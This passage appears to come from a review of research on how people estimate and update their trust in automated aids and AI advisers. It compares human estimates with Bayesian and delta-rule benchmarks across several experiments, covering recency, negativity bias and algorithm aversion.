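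Across all three advisers, participants who answered afterwards put the AI's accuracy at 56% on average, exactly what GPT-4 scored on the full set of 132 transcripts. They were wrong about the low-quality adviser because the researchers had deliberately picked four transcripts on which the model failed and gave participants no indication of this. Their answer was an accurate guess about how well GPT-4 does at this game, though luck probably played a large part, so it is not quite fair to call it an overestimate.

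### Two aids at once

When people use more than one aid, their estimate of one can depend on how well another performs. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, 36 participants monitored two gauges while steering a simulated unmanned aircraft. Each gauge had its own aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one perceived reliability for the whole system, rather than judging each aid separately.

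Combining the records of two aids would lead people to underestimate the better aid and overestimate the worse one. If one aid is right in 18 cases out of 20 and the other in 12 out of 20, the combined record is 30 out of 40, and someone who applies it to both will estimate that each is 75% accurate. A researcher who asked only about the better aid would report underestimation, even though the person had counted every success and error correctly but hadn't kept a separate tally for each aid. Steering the aircraft probably made separate tallies harder to keep.

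*Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008) found that participants only partly separated their judgements of two aids. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, unmanned ground vehicles searched an office building, and two "teammates" advised participants on what the vehicles had found. Participants adjusted their trust and reliance to each teammate's actual reliability. When the two differed, however, one teammate's reliability affected how reliable participants thought the other was. The size and direction of this effect depended on whether Ross had described the pair as two humans, two similar robots or two dissimilar robots. An unreliable aid therefore does not always make another aid seem less reliable, and may sometimes make it seem more reliable.

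Some mixing is reasonable because two aids from the same manufacturer may share hardware, software or training data, in which case one aid's record is evidence about the other. If a user initially believes that both aids are right about 75% of the time, and gives that belief the weight of ten cases, the benchmark after the records above would be 85% for the better aid and 65% for the worse one. If each aid maintained its accuracy over 200 cases, the estimates should move apart to 89% and 61%. Giving both aids the same estimate after that much experience would be a mistake.

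The order in which people encounter the aids may also matter. Zhang and colleagues had 36 students sort shapes into two categories with suggestions from an aid that was right either 82% or 50% of the time. The students used each aid in a separate session. In a second experiment, three aids of differing reliability appeared in random order, and their reliability affected performance less. The researchers measured speed and accuracy, not beliefs, but the result is consistent with people finding it hard to keep track of several aids at once.

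### Underestimation or a pull towards the middle

Participants in the lie-detection experiment overestimated two of the three advisers, so underestimation is not a general rule. Estimates may instead be pulled towards some middle value, so that people underrate good aids, overrate bad ones and are about right somewhere in between. Both explanations predict that people will underestimate good aids, so studies of good aids can't be used to decide between them. Most of the evidence for underestimation comes from aids that were right at least three-quarters of the time.

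A pull toward the middle fits more of the results, but the middle varies between experiments. In the lie-detection experiment, average estimates rose so slowly with true accuracy that, if the trend continued, people would estimate about 61% for an adviser that was right 95% of the time. The average estimate in Carragher and colleagues' face-matching experiment was much higher, at 88%, but those participants had been told that their system was 95% accurate, while the people judging the lie detector had been given no such figure. Estimates therefore seem to fall between an aid's actual accuracy and the accuracy the person expected, and to be closer to the expected accuracy when the person has learned little about the aid.

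A pull towards prior expectations is the best single description of these experiments, but it probably does not account for all of the underestimation of good aids. The main exception is the warehouse experiment. Participants were told that the aid was 75% accurate and then experienced that accuracy, so they had no obvious reason to expect anything lower. Either they did not believe the figure, or something else lowered their estimates.

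### Caution, scales and bias

Even the beta-binomial benchmark estimate is, on average, somewhat below a good aid's true accuracy. With a flat prior, the expected shortfall is (2*p* − 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), where *p* is the aid's true accuracy and *n* is the number of cases. For an aid that is right 80% of the time, the shortfall is 2.7 percentage points after 20 cases and 0.3 points after 200. For an aid that is right less than half the time, the shortfall is negative, meaning the benchmark estimate is too high on average.

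Caution can therefore explain a gap of a few points after a short block, but not a large gap after a long one. Someone who estimated an aid's accuracy at 70% after 200 cases, when it was actually 80%, would have to have started with an estimate of 50%, held as firmly as if it were based on 100 cases. Hardly anyone would have grounds for such a firm belief about an unfamiliar program. Caution also doesn't explain the warehouse result unless participants discounted what they had heard, because if the prior and the record are both 75%, the benchmark estimate is 75% however much weight each receives.

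In the lie-detection experiment, by contrast, people's estimates were consistent with the benchmark. They did not know which guesses were right, so they had almost no evidence and should have stayed close to their initial estimates. If they had learned the answers, people with a flat prior should have estimated 29% for the low-quality adviser, 43% for the medium and 57% for the high. Five cases would still have been too few to justify an estimate of 20% for the low-quality adviser.

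Random answers can also pull the average estimate toward the middle of the scale. If one person in ten answers at random on a scale from 0% to 100% and everyone else gives the correct figure, the average estimate will be 90.5% for an aid that is right 95% of the time and 72.5% for one that is right 75% of the time. A small underestimate in the warehouse task could come from careless answers like these.

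Careless answers do not explain the lie-detection results. Random answers on a scale from 0 to 5 would average 2.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. The 274 participants averaged 2.8, with a standard deviation of 1.16, so their answers clustered around 3. They may have believed that an AI would be right 60% of the time, or they may have had no idea and chosen an answer near the middle of the scale.

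The remaining possibility is a real bias against the aid. People might remember its errors better than its successes, or give each error more weight than the benchmark allows. Zhang and colleagues suggest that underestimation may come from a perfect automation schema, the expectation that a machine will be flawless. An average estimate at the end of a block is poor evidence for any of these processes, because very different ones can lead to the same number. The table below gives the estimates that four imaginary people would reach for three aids:

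| True accuracy | Benchmark, flat prior, 20 cases | Benchmark, flat prior, 200 cases | Moves the observed share a fifth of the way to 50% | Counts every error twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 30% | 34% | 18% |
| 60% | 59% | 60% | 58% | 43% |
| 90% | 86% | 90% | 82% | 82% |

When an aid is 90% accurate, the person who drifts towards the centre of the scale and the person who double-counts errors give the same estimate. Their estimates differ by 15 points when the aid is 60% accurate and by 16 points when it is 30% accurate. An experiment can therefore tell the two apart only if it includes mediocre or poor aids, however many people take part. Participants would also need to see the right answer after each case so that they could count the aid's errors.

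Testing the same aids over blocks of 20 and 200 cases would distinguish both of these participants from the cautious one, whose estimates approach the aid's actual accuracy with experience. Researchers should also ask participants to estimate the aid's accuracy before the first case and to say how sure they are. Otherwise, researchers cannot tell whether a participant began with a firm low opinion of the aid or is ignoring its successes.

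Changing the ends of the scale would show how much of the pull toward the centre comes from the scale. The centre is 50% on a scale from 0% to 100%, but 75% on a scale from 50% to 100%. If people estimate that an aid that is right 60% of the time is right 58% of the time on the first scale and 63% on the second, the scale is affecting their answers. If they give the same number on both, that number probably reflects what they believe.

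Researchers could test whether a bias is specific to machines by showing everyone the same run of successes and failures and telling some of them that it came from a person. If both groups underestimated reliability equally, that would suggest a general difficulty in judging proportions. Ross made a similar comparison but measured whether participants agreed with advice, not how reliable they thought its source was. After an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with a teammate they believed was human than with a robot that had made the same error, the opposite of what we would expect if people were especially intolerant of machine errors.

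## How estimates move after each success and failure

Researchers who ask for an estimate after every case, instead of once at the end of a block, can see how much the estimate rises after each success and falls after each error. They can then test which rule for learning from experience best fits these changes.

### Experiments with an aid whose accuracy changes

The most detailed data come from three experiments with students at the University of Western Australia. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) describes two of them, and the same team published the third separately. Students classified ships on a map display into six types by applying a set of rules. For each ship, a student chose a type and rated how likely that choice was to be right, then saw a simulated aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it.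 After being shown the right answer, the student estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct, using a slider from 0 to 100 that started at 50 every time.

In seven of the eight groups, the aid's accuracy changed at least once, without warning:

| Experiment | Group | Ships 1–40 | Ships 41–80 | Ships 81–120 | Ships 121–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High start | 90% | 75% | 75% | – |
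| 1 | Low start | 60% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 2 | Constant | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | Switching, high start | 95% | 55% | 95% | 55% |
| 2 | Switching, low start | 55% | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| 3 | Small drop | 90% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | Medium drop | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | Large drop | 90% | 30% | 90% | 90% |

The researchers told students in the third experiment that the aid had been 90% accurate in the past, and told the others nothing about its accuracy. The aid's errors were unrelated to the ships' features, so students could learn how often it was wrong but not when to expect an error. The analysis covers 240 people, about 30 per group, after the researchers excluded 20 who did not seem to be engaging with the question.

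On average, estimates moved towards the aid's current accuracy but never fully caught up with it. In 2024, members of the team fitted the data with learning models that include an initial estimate for each person. In the second experiment, the average initial estimate was between 67% and 74% in all three groups, so people who knew nothing about the aid apparently expected it to be right about 70% of the time. That was much too low for the group whose aid started at 95% and too high for the group whose aid started at 55%. People who had heard the 90% figure started higher, at 77% to 84%, but still below that figure.

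These starting points are rough estimates. In the first experiment, the starting points from the models were 58% for one group and 78% for the other, although neither group had yet seen anything that could have made their expectations differ.

The latest outcome strongly influenced the students' next estimate. Some movement is correct, but the beta-binomial benchmark soon moves little with each new outcome. After 100 cases with an aid that is right 75% of the time, one more error should lower the estimate by only about 0.7 percentage points. The students changed their estimates much more than that. This is a recency effect, meaning that they gave the latest outcomes more weight than earlier ones.

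In these experiments, the latest outcome was a slightly misleading guide to the next one because the researchers fixed the number of errors in each block. When the aid was 75% accurate in the first experiment, every block of eight ships contained exactly two errors. If the order within a block was random, the aid was right about the next ship 86% of the time after an error and 71% of the time after a success. Students had no reason to expect this pattern, and their estimates fell after errors and rose after successes.

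### The delta rule

The simplest explanation of a recency effect is the delta rule, which psychologists have used to describe many kinds of learning. The person compares the latest outcome with what they expected and moves the estimate part of the way towards the outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate is between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an estimate of 0.90, an error gives 0.90 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.90) = 0.81, and a success gives 0.90 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.91. As with the benchmark, an error moves a high estimate further than a success does, here nine times as far.

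The benchmark is also a delta rule, but its learning rate shrinks with experience. With a flat prior, the rate is 1/3 for the first case, 1/10 for the eighth and 1/100 for the ninety-eighth. Someone with a constant learning rate of 0.1 therefore updates as strongly on the thousandth case as the benchmark does on the eighth. In that person's estimate, the latest case always has 10% of the weight, the one before it 9% and the one before that 8.1%. The last seven cases have just over half of the weight, however long the record is.

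A high learning rate lets a person respond quickly when the aid's reliability changes, but it also makes the estimate fluctuate more when reliability stays the same. The table compares constant learning rates with the benchmark's plain count. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate for an aid that stays 90% accurate.

| Rule | Cases needed to move halfway to a new level | Fluctuation around 90% |
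|---|---|---|
| Delta rule, learning rate 0.03 | 23 | 3.7 points |
| Delta rule, learning rate 0.10 | 7 | 6.9 points |
| Delta rule, learning rate 0.35 | 2 | 13.8 points |
| Plain count, after 40 cases | 42 | 4.5 points |
| Plain count, after 400 cases | 402 | 1.5 points |

A version of the rule called the two-kernel delta rule avoids some of this trade-off. The person keeps two running estimates, a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high learning rate, and normally reports the slow one. If the two differ by more than some threshold, the person takes this as a sign that the aid has changed and reports the fast one instead.

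This rule can make reported estimates jump. In the high-start group of the first experiment, the fitted learning rates averaged 0.03 and 0.35, and the threshold averaged 31 points. Suppose someone with those values starts with both estimates at 90%. After one error, the slow estimate is 87% and the fast one is 59%. The gap of about 29 points is under the threshold, so the person reports 87%. After a second error, the estimates are 85% and 38%, and the person reports 38% because the gap now exceeds the threshold. One success then raises the fast estimate to 60%, the gap falls back under the threshold, and the person reports 85%. The averages may not describe any real student, but they show how a person could seem to panic and recover within three cases while their slow estimate barely changed.

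### Memory and change detection

The team also tested three models in which people recall particular cases instead of keeping a running average. In the first, the person bases the estimate on one remembered case, usually a recent one. In the second, the person bases it on either the latest case or the average of all cases so far. In the third, called contingent sampling, the person looks for earlier times when the aid's results followed the same sequence as its latest ones, such as a success followed by an error, and recalls what happened next.

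In a change-detection model, people keep their estimate until the evidence against it becomes strong enough, then consider whether the aid has changed. If they decide that it has, they start a new count from the suspected moment of change and ignore everything before it. They can also reverse that decision later.

The other two models were a static Bayesian model, which is the beta-binomial rule with a prior fitted to each person, and a model in which people do not learn. A good learning model should at least do better than the no-learning model.

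### Which rule describes people best

The two-speed delta rule fit the estimates best in seven of the eight groups, after a penalty for its extra parameters. A memory-sampling model fit best in the switching group that started low, but excluding one participant with an unusual pattern of answers put the two-speed rule first there too. The ordinary delta rule also did fairly well, coming second in five groups, but a learning rate high enough to match the jumps after single outcomes was too high to match the slow drift over dozens of ships.

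Even in the constant group, where the static Bayesian model correctly assumed unchanging accuracy, it fitted worse than the model with no learning. Recency therefore did not depend on actual changes in the aid's accuracy. But nobody had told these students that the accuracy was constant, so they may have been watching for changes.

Contingent sampling fitted very poorly because each block had a fixed number of errors. A student who remembered what usually followed an error would have raised their estimate after one, but students mostly lowered theirs.

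The group results hide large differences between individuals. One model was clearly better than the rest for 83% of participants. Among those people, the share that each model described best varied widely from group to group:

| Model | Lowest share in any group | Highest share in any group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-speed delta rule | 17% | 48% |
| Ordinary delta rule | 5% | 22% |
| Change detection | 4% | 37% |
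| Recalling recent cases (two models together) | 0% | 43% |
| Static Bayesian | 0% | 9% |
| No learning | 4% | 47% |

The two-speed rule is therefore the best single description of these groups, but most people did not clearly follow it. With about 30 people per group, the exact shares are uncertain. The "no learning" share was highest in the group with the small drop, where the aid made 12 errors in the bad period instead of the usual 4. Some of these people may not have tried to learn. Others may have learned something the analysis missed, because individual answers typically differed from the two-speed model's predictions by 10 to 20 points.

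The slider may also have affected which model fit best. In some earlier experiments on learning probabilities, the slider stayed at the person's last answer, and the change-detection model fit better. Leaving the handle in place takes no effort, so beliefs that changed gradually could have looked as if they changed in occasional jumps.

### Estimates that do not move

A different experiment suggests that people often report no change. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed data from 240 people who worked with AI assistance on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten cases of each. After every case, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported how likely it was to be right in future. The new report was identical to the old one in 67.3% of cases and differed by less than five points in another 9.1%.

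Biswas and colleagues compared these movements with a beta-binomial benchmark. For every point the benchmark moved, people's reports moved by about half a point (0.494). Excluding reports that had not changed raised the figure to 0.949.

Biswas and colleagues warn against reading that second figure as evidence that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn at all, because rounding can inflate it. If the correct change were always two points, and everyone made it but rounded their answer to the nearest five, about 60% of reports would stay the same and 40% would move by five points. The average movement would be exactly right, but the reports that moved would have moved two and a half times as far as they should. A figure of 0.949 among the reports that moved is therefore compatible with learning too little overall. Rounding alone should not halve the average movement, although ten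 cases may be too few for some small changes of belief to add up to a change in the rounded answer.

People were more likely to change their report when the outcome was further from what they had expected. This resembles the two-speed rule, in which most outcomes hardly affect the estimate but a run of surprises changes it a lot. The students, who saw 100 or more cases, overreacted to the latest ship relative to a plain count, while the people in the reanalysis, who saw ten, underreacted. The results differ partly because the benchmark moves much more at the beginning, so the same reaction can be too small for the fifth case and too large for the hundredth.

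### Learning when an aid is right

The delta rule can also describe how people learn which of an aid's judgements to believe. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people watch moving dots of different colours and then see a simulated AI's verdict on which colour was most common, along with its confidence. Participants said whether the AI was right and immediately learned if they were correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score could help them judge the AI's answer. The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence was reasonable in one group, too high in another, too low in a third and backwards in the fourth, where high confidence usually meant it was wrong.

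Over 50 trials, people became much better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones:

| AI's confidence | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Backwards | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain this with two quantities that each person updates after every trial. Baseline trust raises or lowers the perceived accuracy of all the AI's verdicts. Sensitivity to confidence determines how much more a person believes a confident verdict than a doubtful one. Both change in proportion to the gap between the outcome and what the person expected, as in the delta rule. According to the fitted model, the average participant initially believed the AI was right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence, and about 89% when it reported 90%.

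People can correct for an AI's overconfidence or underconfidence mainly by changing their baseline trust. Backwards confidence is harder to correct for because they have to reverse the sign of their sensitivity to the AI's confidence. In the backwards-confidence group, 44% of participants were still right on no more than 60% of the later trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. These participants' sensitivity had fallen to almost zero, so they had learned to ignore the AI's confidence but not to read it in reverse. An estimate of the AI's overall accuracy would not show this learning, because the AI was right 50% of the time throughout.

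### How long a bad period counts

Hutchinson and colleagues found that people who had seen an aid go through a period of low reliability still gave lower estimates after it became highly reliable again. A person who counted every case equally would show the same effect, so it need not mean that people gave the failures extra weight.

In the group with the largest drop, the aid was right for 90% of the first 40 ships, 30% of the next 40 and 90% of the last 80. The table gives the average estimates of three imaginary students in this group, who all begin at 90%. One uses the plain count and gives the initial belief the weight of two cases, and the other two use the delta rule.

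| After ship | Aid's accuracy on the last 20 ships | Plain count | Learning rate 0.03 | Learning rate 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 60 | 30% | 71% | 63% | 37% |
| 80 | 30% | 61% | 48% | 31% |
| 100 | 90% | 66% | 67% | 83% |
| 120 | 90% | 70% | 78% | 89% |
| 160 | 90% | 75% | 86% | 90% |

After 80 ships of renewed good performance, the person who counts everything equally would still estimate 75%, which is 15 points too low. 75% is a fair summary of the whole record but a poor forecast for the next ship, which is what the researchers asked about. The estimate of the student with a learning rate of 0.10 would have recovered almost completely after 40 ships. Estimates that stay low are therefore evidence of slow learning. Only estimates that stay low for longer than equal counting predicts would suggest that people give bad periods extra weight.

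The two-speed rule can produce both strong recency and lasting damage, which may seem contradictory because a person who cares mostly about the latest cases should soon forget a bad period. The fast estimate makes answers jump after surprises, while the slow one, whose average learning rate was between 0.01 and 0.04 in these groups, preserves the effect of the bad period.

### Aids that get steadily better or worse

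Real aids may also improve or decline gradually. Researchers at Dalhousie University studied this by asking people to judge, with advice from a simulated aid, whether a pattern of coloured squares was mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust in the aid every ten trials.

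Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) report in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* that trust declined in both groups in the first experiment, including the group whose aid was improving. In a follow-up with an aid that started at 70%, trust rose as the aid improved, then levelled off. A very poor start may therefore damage trust more than a mediocre one.

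Holland and colleagues repeated the original schedules with 80 people, who now answered once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Trust did not change significantly in either group. But people switched to the aid's answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. The difference between the two trends was significant, although neither trend was significant alone. People in these experiments never learned the right answers, so they had little evidence about the aid's accuracy and might reasonably have missed the change.

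Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, ruled out that explanation by giving another 80 people the right answer after every trial. Trust still stayed flat, both in the group whose aid improved and in the group whose aid declined, but it was higher throughout in the second group, which had started with the accurate aid. None of the learning rules predicts this. Under the plain count, the estimate for the improving aid would have risen from 50% after the first block to 75% after the last, and the estimate for the declining aid would have fallen from 100% to 75%. With a learning rate of 0.10, the estimate would have ended near 100% for the improving aid and near 50% for the declining one.

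People's trust may have stayed where first impressions set it, or it may have depended on something other than perceived accuracy. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because nobody asked participants how often the aid was right. The difference between the groups is also less certain than it looks, because the published statistics appear to count one person's repeated answers as answers from different people.

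### Why early failures might do more damage

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, offer another explanation of why a bad start matters. They simulated users with ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and decision-making. Their model, which has no special mechanism for trust, stores each experience with an aid and forms expectations by blending similar memories, giving more weight to those that are easier to recall.

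Recall depends on how often and how recently something happened. In the model, each occurrence adds 1 ÷ √*t* to a memory's strength, where *t* is the time since that occurrence. An event contributes half as much after four units of time as after one, and a tenth as much after a hundred. An event's influence therefore fades quickly at first and then very slowly, whereas the delta rule reduces it by the same proportion at every step. Recent events dominate the memory, but old failures can still contribute to it.

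The model simulated people in an earlier experiment who searched aerial images for a target. They could get a pointer from an automated assistant, which was instant but right only 70% of the time, or from a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds. Information about the age of the assistant's data, the number of sensors or both helped people guess when the assistant would be right. On average, people estimated the assistant's reliability at 74% to 82%, depending on which information they had, and the model's estimates were 77% to 81%.

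All of these estimates are above 70%, but they may not be mistakes. The model tended to choose the assistant when the information looked favourable, and on those trials the assistant was right 77% to 82% of the time. If people did the same, their estimates were close to the accuracy of the advice they had requested.

Lebiere and colleagues then added extra failures that lowered the assistant's overall reliability from 70% to about 63%. When the simulated users could see only the age of the data, they chose the commander 28% of the time without the extra failures, 40% when the failures were spread evenly, and 49% when the failures all came in the first third of the session. Failures concentrated in the middle third had about the same effect as evenly spread ones, so the larger effect in the first third came from the failures' early timing.

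A likely reason is that users who avoid an aid stop seeing how it performs. Someone who switches to the commander after several early failures may never find out that the assistant has improved. This cannot explain the lasting effects in the ship experiments, where students saw the aid's performance on every ship whether or not they accepted its advice. It is also unclear whether early failures lowered the simulated users' estimates, because the paper's text reports a fall but its table shows slightly higher estimates than without the extra failures. Lebiere and colleagues did not test the prediction on people.

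### When recency makes sense

Giving extra weight to recent cases is a mistake only if the aid's reliability is stable and the person has good reason to know it. Suppose an operator watches an aid get 950 of 1,000 cases right, and then an attacker tampers with it, reducing its accuracy to 50%. After 20 more cases, the plain count still gives an estimate of about 94%, while a person with a learning rate of 0.10 would estimate about 55%. But that person's estimate would also have wandered by about five points in either direction before the tampering, when the aid's accuracy wasn't changing.

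Even a sudden, large drop in confidence can be reasonable. For example, a user might know that an aid is normally 90% accurate but sometimes develops a fault that lowers its accuracy to 30%, and might think there is a 2.5% chance that this has just happened. An error is seven times as likely if the aid is faulty, so one error raises the probability of a fault to 15%, and the user's estimate of accuracy on the next case should fall to 81%. A second error in a row raises the probability of a fault to 56%, and the estimate should fall to 57%. A user who ignored the possibility of a fault would attribute both errors to chance.

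How much weight recent cases should get thus depends on how often the aid changes and by how much. In the ship experiments, accuracy changed at most once every 40 ships, so a fast learning rate of 0.35, which gives half the weight to the last two cases, would be far too high if a person used it all the time. Using it only after a run of surprises is more defensible. People would also need experience of how the aid tends to change, and 160 ships with at most three changes give them little.

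Small changes are hard to detect under any rule. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses data that Tan and colleagues published in 2026. Their experiment tested whether 60 people noticed unannounced losses of 5% or 10% in an aid that had been 75% or 90% reliable. An aid that slips from 90% to 85% will make an average of 15 errors per 100 cases instead of 10. But in any 100 cases, an aid that is still 90% accurate has about a 7% chance of making at least 15 errors, and one that has slipped to 85% has about a 10% chance of making 10 or fewer. A user who has not noticed such a loss after 20 or 40 cases may therefore have been paying full attention.

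## Whether errors count for more than they should

People often say that users are too hard on machines that make mistakes. They may mean that an error changes a user's estimate of reliability more than a success does, that it changes the estimate more than the benchmark warrants, or that people judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same mistake. Plenty of evidence shows that errors change estimates more than successes do, but that alone does not mean users are reasoning badly.

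### The 19-to-1 ratio

If a user's belief about an aid's reliability is a beta distribution with parameters 19 and 1, the user's estimate is 0.95, held as firmly as if it rested on 20 cases. One success raises the estimate to 20 ÷ 21, a gain of about 0.002. One error lowers it to 19 ÷ 21, a loss of about 0.045. The loss is 19 times the gain, even though the user gave both cases the same weight. After the error, 19 successes in a row would bring the estimate back to 0.95. An aid that is right 95% of the time makes one error for every 19 successes, so the small rises and large falls cancel out in the long run.

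More generally, if the estimate is *m* and carries the weight of *n* cases, a success adds (1 − *m*) ÷ (*n* + 1) and an error subtracts *m* ÷ (*n* + 1). The ratio of the two is *m* ÷ (1 − *m*), however firmly the person holds the belief. The delta rule gives the same ratio. For estimates with the weight of 20 cases, the changes are these:

| Estimate | Rise after a success | Fall after an error | Fall ÷ rise |
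|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 points | 1.4 points | 0.4 |
| 50% | 2.4 points | 2.4 points | 1 |
| 70% | 1.4 points | 3.3 points | 2.3 |
| 90% | 0.5 points | 4.3 points | 9 |
| 95% | 0.2 points | 4.5 points | 19 |
| 99% | 0.05 points | 4.7 points | 99 |

Some well-known results can therefore be explained without a bias. In an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust in it after every trial. Yang, Schemanske and Searle recount in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) that trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after faults on trials 26 and 40. A person with a flat prior who had seen 25 faultless trials should raise their estimate by 0.1 points after another success and lower it by 3.4 points after a fault, a ratio of 26 to 1. In a control task with an aid that diagnosed faults, Reichenbach, Onnasch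 and Manzey also found that failures changed trust more than correct recommendations did, as the benchmark predicts.

### Trust after each success and failure

Yang and colleagues studied an aid that failed more often. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then took a memory test, in which each trial paired a picture they had seen with a distractor that resembled either that picture or another they had seen. On each of 40 trials, participants chose a picture, saw a simulated aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a line from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely". The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

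Failures again affected trust more than successes did, which the researchers call negativity bias. If the ratings had been sound estimates of reliability, the average fall after a failure would have been 2.3 times the average rise after a success for someone who estimated 70%, and nine times for someone who estimated 90%. A larger effect of failures therefore does not by itself show that people overweighted them. In addition, the ratings measured trust rather than perceived reliability.

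Another result is harder to explain if people simply counted the aid's errors. A failure lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong, which the researchers attribute to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. Their example is a diagnostic system that wrongly tells two men they are at low risk of colon cancer. One man has a colonoscopy anyway and survives, while the other doesn't and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake both times, so both cases should lower an estimate of its accuracy equally. In the experiment, though, participants whose final answers were wrong had often followed the aid, and they may have trusted it more to begin with, which would have left their trust more room to fall.

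How much trust changed also depended on the participant's own first choice. The aid's success raised trust more if the participant had first chosen the wrong picture, and its failure lowered trust slightly more if the participant had first chosen the right one, though the second effect was only marginally significant. Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect and treat it as a bias. It could also be a reasonable response to difficulty, because an aid that succeeds where a person failed has probably handled a hard case.

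People can also give errors less weight than successes. Li and Steyvers fitted separate learning rates for right and wrong verdicts in their experiment with coloured dots. In the group with an overconfident AI, errors counted about 1.6 times as much as successes (learning rates for baseline trust of 0.46 and 0.29). In the group with an underconfident AI, successes counted about 3.6 times as much as errors (0.51 and 0.14). Li and Steyvers argue that people learned most from the outcomes that were most informative about each AI, such as a confident verdict that proved wrong. A fixed tendency to overweight errors would have produced the same imbalance in both groups.

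### Measuring how far an error should lower an estimate

To judge whether someone lowered an estimate too much, a researcher needs to know how firmly the person held it. In the experiment that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed, participants said before each task what they would believe about the AI after seeing it get one case right, and after seeing it get one case wrong. Under the benchmark, the gap between the two answers is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), where *n* is the weight of the initial belief. For example, someone who starts at 80% and would move to 82% after a success or 72% after an error holds the initial belief with the weight of nine cases.

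The benchmark cannot fit a person who would move to 82% after a success or 60% after an error, whatever weight it uses. The first answer implies a weight of nine cases and the second only three, so this person plans to overweight errors. Participants' answers gave a usable weight in only 440 of the 720 blocks of trials. Biswas and colleagues assumed a weight of ten cases for another 216 blocks and calculated no benchmark for the rest. The people whose answers they replaced with this default may well have included some who planned to overweight errors.

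An apparent bias can also arise because participants tended to leave their reports unchanged unless an outcome surprised them. For someone who expects a 90% success rate, a success is 10 points from that expectation and an error is 90 points from it. That person might lower the report after each error but raise it only after every fifth success. A researcher looking at single trials would see falls after errors and usually no change after successes, even if the changes balanced out over the whole session. Some participants never changed their report within a task, so neither errors nor successes seemed to count for them.

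### The perfect automation schema

Dzindolet and colleagues, who ran the experiments with camouflaged soldiers, developed the idea that people start with a perfect automation schema. On this account, people know that humans make mistakes but expect machines to work perfectly, so after an error they lose more trust in a machine than in a person.

A high expectation need not make a user's estimate fall far after an error, as the benchmark shows, but expecting the aid to be either perfect or broken does. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that an aid is perfect and a 20% chance that it is broken and right only half the time, which gives an estimate of 90%. One error proves that the aid is not perfect, so the estimate should fall to 50%. A user with the same estimate but a beta prior worth 20 cases should lower it only to 86%. Both users reason correctly from their prior beliefs.

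A long run of successes also makes the fall after an error larger for the all-or-nothing user and smaller for the user with the beta prior. After ten successes, the all-or-nothing user is almost certain that the aid is perfect, and one error lowers the estimate from nearly 100% to 50%. The same error lowers the other user's estimate from 93% to 90%.

Questionnaire research fits this distinction. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, earlier researchers separately measured high expectations of automation and the belief that automation either works perfectly or not at all. The two were weakly correlated, and only the all-or-nothing belief predicted how much trust fell after errors.

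Most people also do not seem to expect perfection. In the ship-classification experiments, people who knew nothing about the aid initially estimated its reliability at around 70%, and in the lie-detection experiment people expected GPT-4 to be right about 60% of the time. These experiments involved hard judgements, and people may expect more of a calculator or a smoke detector.

### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

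*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people judge machines too harshly. Its five experiments compared people with statistical models. In three of them, participants predicted how well business students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The models and their errors were real. The models beat participants in every experiment, and in the airline task participants' average error was nearly twice the model's.

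In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to first see results from the model, human forecasts, both or neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own but in one experiment those of someone from an earlier session. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, including most of those who had seen it outperform a person.

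The bonus choice is a measure of reliance. Dietvorst and colleagues also asked what people believed about the model, and most of those answers were too generous even after people had seen it err:

| Question about the model | Had not seen its results | Had seen its results | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts within 5 percentiles (first student experiment) | 47–48% | 28–37% | 18% |
| Forecasts within 5 percentiles (last student experiment) | 51–53% | 38–43% | 18% |
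| States ranked exactly right, out of 50 (larger airline experiment) | 25–30 | 15–16 | 6 |
| Average error in ranks (larger airline experiment) | 4.9–5.1 | 5.8–6.5 | 4.3 |

The actual figure of 18% can be calculated from the bonuses. Each forecast within 5 percentiles paid $1, and ten of the model's forecasts would have earned about $1.78 on average.

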